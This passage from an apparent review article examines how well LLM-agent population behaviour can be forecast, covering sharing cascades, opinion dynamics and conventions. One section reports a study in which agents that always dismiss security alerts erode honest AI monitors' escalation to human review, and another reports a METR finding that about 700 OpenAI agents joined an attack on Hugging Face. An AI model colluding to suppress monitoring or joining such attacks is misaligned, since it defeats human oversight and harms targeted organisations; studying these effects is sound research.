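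They point out that this success is expected. Their agents have no memory and see only the post, m and k, and the measurement used the same prompts as the simulation. The forecasts could fail mainly through errors in the measured frequencies, which were at most a few percentage points, or through approximations in the theory. The experiment also used one small model, Mistral 7B, with one prompt and four posts. It shows that the calculation works when its inputs are right, but most of what we learn from it comes from the forecasts that failed.

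### Leaving out the number of contacts

Earlier forecasts usually assumed that every agent faces the same situation. In a group where every agent sees all the others, an agent's response depends on one number, such as the fraction who hold an opinion. On a network, the fraction of an agent's contacts who share a post is not enough to predict whether the agent will share it. Agents with 2 sharing contacts out of 10 shared at most 1% of the time, while agents with 20 out of 100 shared between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post.

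When Baumann and Starnini averaged the response over all numbers of contacts, so that it depended only on the fraction who had shared, the forecast of the post's final reach was off by an average of 14% of the population. The errors were largest on the network with hubs, where about 71% of agents have three to five contacts and a few have more than a hundred. A plain average over the possible numbers of contacts therefore gives most of the weight to high numbers that very few agents have. Agents with that many contacts share after a much smaller fraction of their contacts have done so, so the averaged forecast predicted that posts would spread through the whole network from almost no seeds.

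Weighting the average by each kind of agent's share of the population reduced the typical error to about 9%, but it made some forecasts worse. A forecaster also can't apply a standard correction, because the direction of the error depends on the post. Forecasts based on the averaged response usually overestimated the spread, but on the sparsest network they underestimated the reach of the gun post by up to half the population.

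Measuring the response in one large group, as De Marzo and colleagues had done, failed more badly. Baumann and Starnini gave every agent the response of an agent with 155 contacts. When they matched agents by the fraction of contacts who had shared, every post took over every network, starting from the smallest number of seeds. When they matched by the number who had shared, hardly any post spread.

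### Better forecasts of agents, worse forecasts of the group

With more complicated agents, the forecaster can't measure every situation and has to fit a formula to some of them. El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, did this with about 10,000 simulated communities, mostly of 32 agents. Each agent had its own persona and spent eight rounds exchanging short written arguments with contacts labelled friendly or unfriendly, about mathematics problems and political statements with two possible answers. The formula combines each agent's own leaning with the influence of its contacts, which is much like De Marzo's majority force. El and colleagues report that the formula forecast later opinions from the opening opinions alone better than standard baselines did, including on networks it had not been fitted to.

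Itkin (2026), in *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, reanalysed 9,455 of these recorded communities to check whether better forecasts of single decisions give better forecasts of the group. He fitted simpler formulas with different inputs and tested them on new questions. Adding the contacts' opinions improved the forecasts of single decisions in all 16 combinations of model, question type and test. It also improved the forecasts of the group's average opinion in 14 combinations, but in most of these the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. In five of the 16, the formula forecast the group no better than assuming that nobody would change their mind.

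The most striking reversal occurred in communities of Llama 3.1 8B discussing political statements on an unfamiliar kind of network. This case isn't typical, because Itkin picked it after seeing the results to show the problem clearly. Lower numbers are better in both columns.

| What the formula uses | Error on single decisions | Error on the group's average opinion |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own opinions only | 0.224 | 0.171 |
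| Also the group's average opinion | 0.183 | 0.421 |
| Also the opinions of the agent's contacts | 0.145 | 0.531 |

Opinions run from −1 to 1, so an error of 0.531 puts about 27% of the agents on the wrong side.

This can happen because a formula that forecasts one decision starts from what the agents actually did in the last round, while one that forecasts the whole discussion starts each round from its own previous output, including any errors. Suppose the true β in the majority-following rule is 1.2 and the forecaster estimates 0.95. When 60% of the group holds k, the forecaster gives the next agent a 59% chance of choosing k instead of 62%, a difference that would take thousands of trials to detect. But the forecaster would predict that the group ends up evenly split, when it would actually split 83 to 17.

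Errors about individuals can also cancel out in the total, as with the drivers who toss coins. So the only way to know how well a method forecasts groups is to test it on groups. Seeing the start of a discussion can help more than using a richer formula. In a test on 24 new statements, Itkin let the forecaster see the first three rounds of discussions among Qwen agents. A simple two-state model fitted to those rounds beat the formula that used the whole network, even after he adjusted that formula to the same rounds.

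### A few agents that never change their minds

Flint Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used the less common name. The share of these agents needed to overturn an established convention ranged from 2% of the population for Llama 3 70B to 67% for Llama 2 70B. With Llama 3.1 70B, some conventions were so weak that the population abandoned them even without these agents.

Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, tried to forecast such an effect. Twelve copies of Llama 3.1 8B act as security monitors and decide whether to escalate an alert for human review or dismiss it. As in the naming game, random pairs earn points for making the same choice, and each agent remembers its last five meetings. The attack replaces some of the monitors with agents that always dismiss alerts.

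Testing one agent wasn't enough to predict how a population would handle two nearly identical alerts. Alone, an agent dismissed the first alert 39% of the time and the second 34%. In an honest population, agents dismissed the second more often than the first, by 28 percentage points. A forecast built from a single agent's answers to invented memories overestimated the second alert's dismissal rate by 18 points.

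Magistrali and Shani therefore measured the response from records of the population before any attack. For each number d of dismissals among the five remembered meetings, they calculated how likely an honest agent was to dismiss, g(d). If honest agents dismiss with probability m and k of the 12 agents are attackers, the chance that a partner dismisses is about

φ = ((12 − k) × m + k) / 12.

The number of dismissals d in an agent's memory then follows from five draws, each a dismissal with probability φ, and g(d) gives a new value of m. The forecast is the value of m for which the new value equals the old one. With four attackers, the forecast is 65.4% and φ is about 77%, so on average nearly four of the five outcomes an honest agent remembers are dismissals.

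They recorded the forecasts before running the attacks.

| Attackers among 12 agents | Forecast rate of dismissal by honest agents | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.9% | 60.6% |
| 4 | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| 5 | 68.0% | 68.5% |

The errors are all below one percentage point, but the measured rates cover such a narrow range that always forecasting 65% would have missed by less than five points. Forecasts from the same records were also within five points for populations of 24 and 48, though they tended to be slightly too high.

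The method could forecast the average but not when a group would give way, which Magistrali and Shani define as at least three quarters of honest agents dismissing for three rounds in a row. It also did worse when agents could read one another's reasons. The actual rate of dismissal then stayed roughly flat as the number of attackers rose, while the forecast rate kept rising. The response g(d) depends only on the number of dismissals, not on the arguments that came with them.

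After the attackers left, the average rate returned towards its earlier level, even when the attack had lasted 30 rounds. By contrast, a group with a majority force above 1 has two resting points, and a large enough push can move it permanently from one to the other. In the security game, the fitted response was just flat enough to have one resting point. The estimate is too uncertain to rule out two, but the recovery tests suggest one.

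### Tools, mixed models and agents that read the forecast

None of these experiments gave agents tools or long-term plans. An agent that can search the web or run code brings in information from outside the group, so its response no longer depends only on what the other agents did. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The experiments don't cover collective behaviour of that scale or kind.

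Nearly all the groups also consisted of copies of one model. To forecast a mixed group, one needs to know how each model responds and how common it is. Suppose some agents follow the majority with β = 2 and the rest toss coins. A large group can then sustain a majority only if more than half of its agents are followers. With 60% followers, the group settles at about 70 to 30, and with 40% it stays evenly split. A platform that hosts the agents may know the mix, but an outsider probably has to guess.

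Agents could also react to a published forecast. Forecasters could measure this reaction in the same way, by putting the forecast in the prompt and counting the answers, which would give the reaction curve that Simon's pollster needed. Agents that follow the majority might make either of two opposite forecasts come true, as the bank's customers could. These are predictions from the theory, because none of the studies here showed agents a forecast of their own group.

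None of them forecast the behaviour of a population already in use, either. Magistrali and Shani came closest, by fixing their numbers before the attack, but their population was still a simulation. Baumann and Starnini suggest that researchers could use each model's measured responses to forecast a population's behaviour before it is deployed, once they have tested such forecasts on real social networks. The forecaster would need to know who follows whom, but outsiders rarely have a complete map of a real network, and the network changes as accounts join, leave and follow one another.
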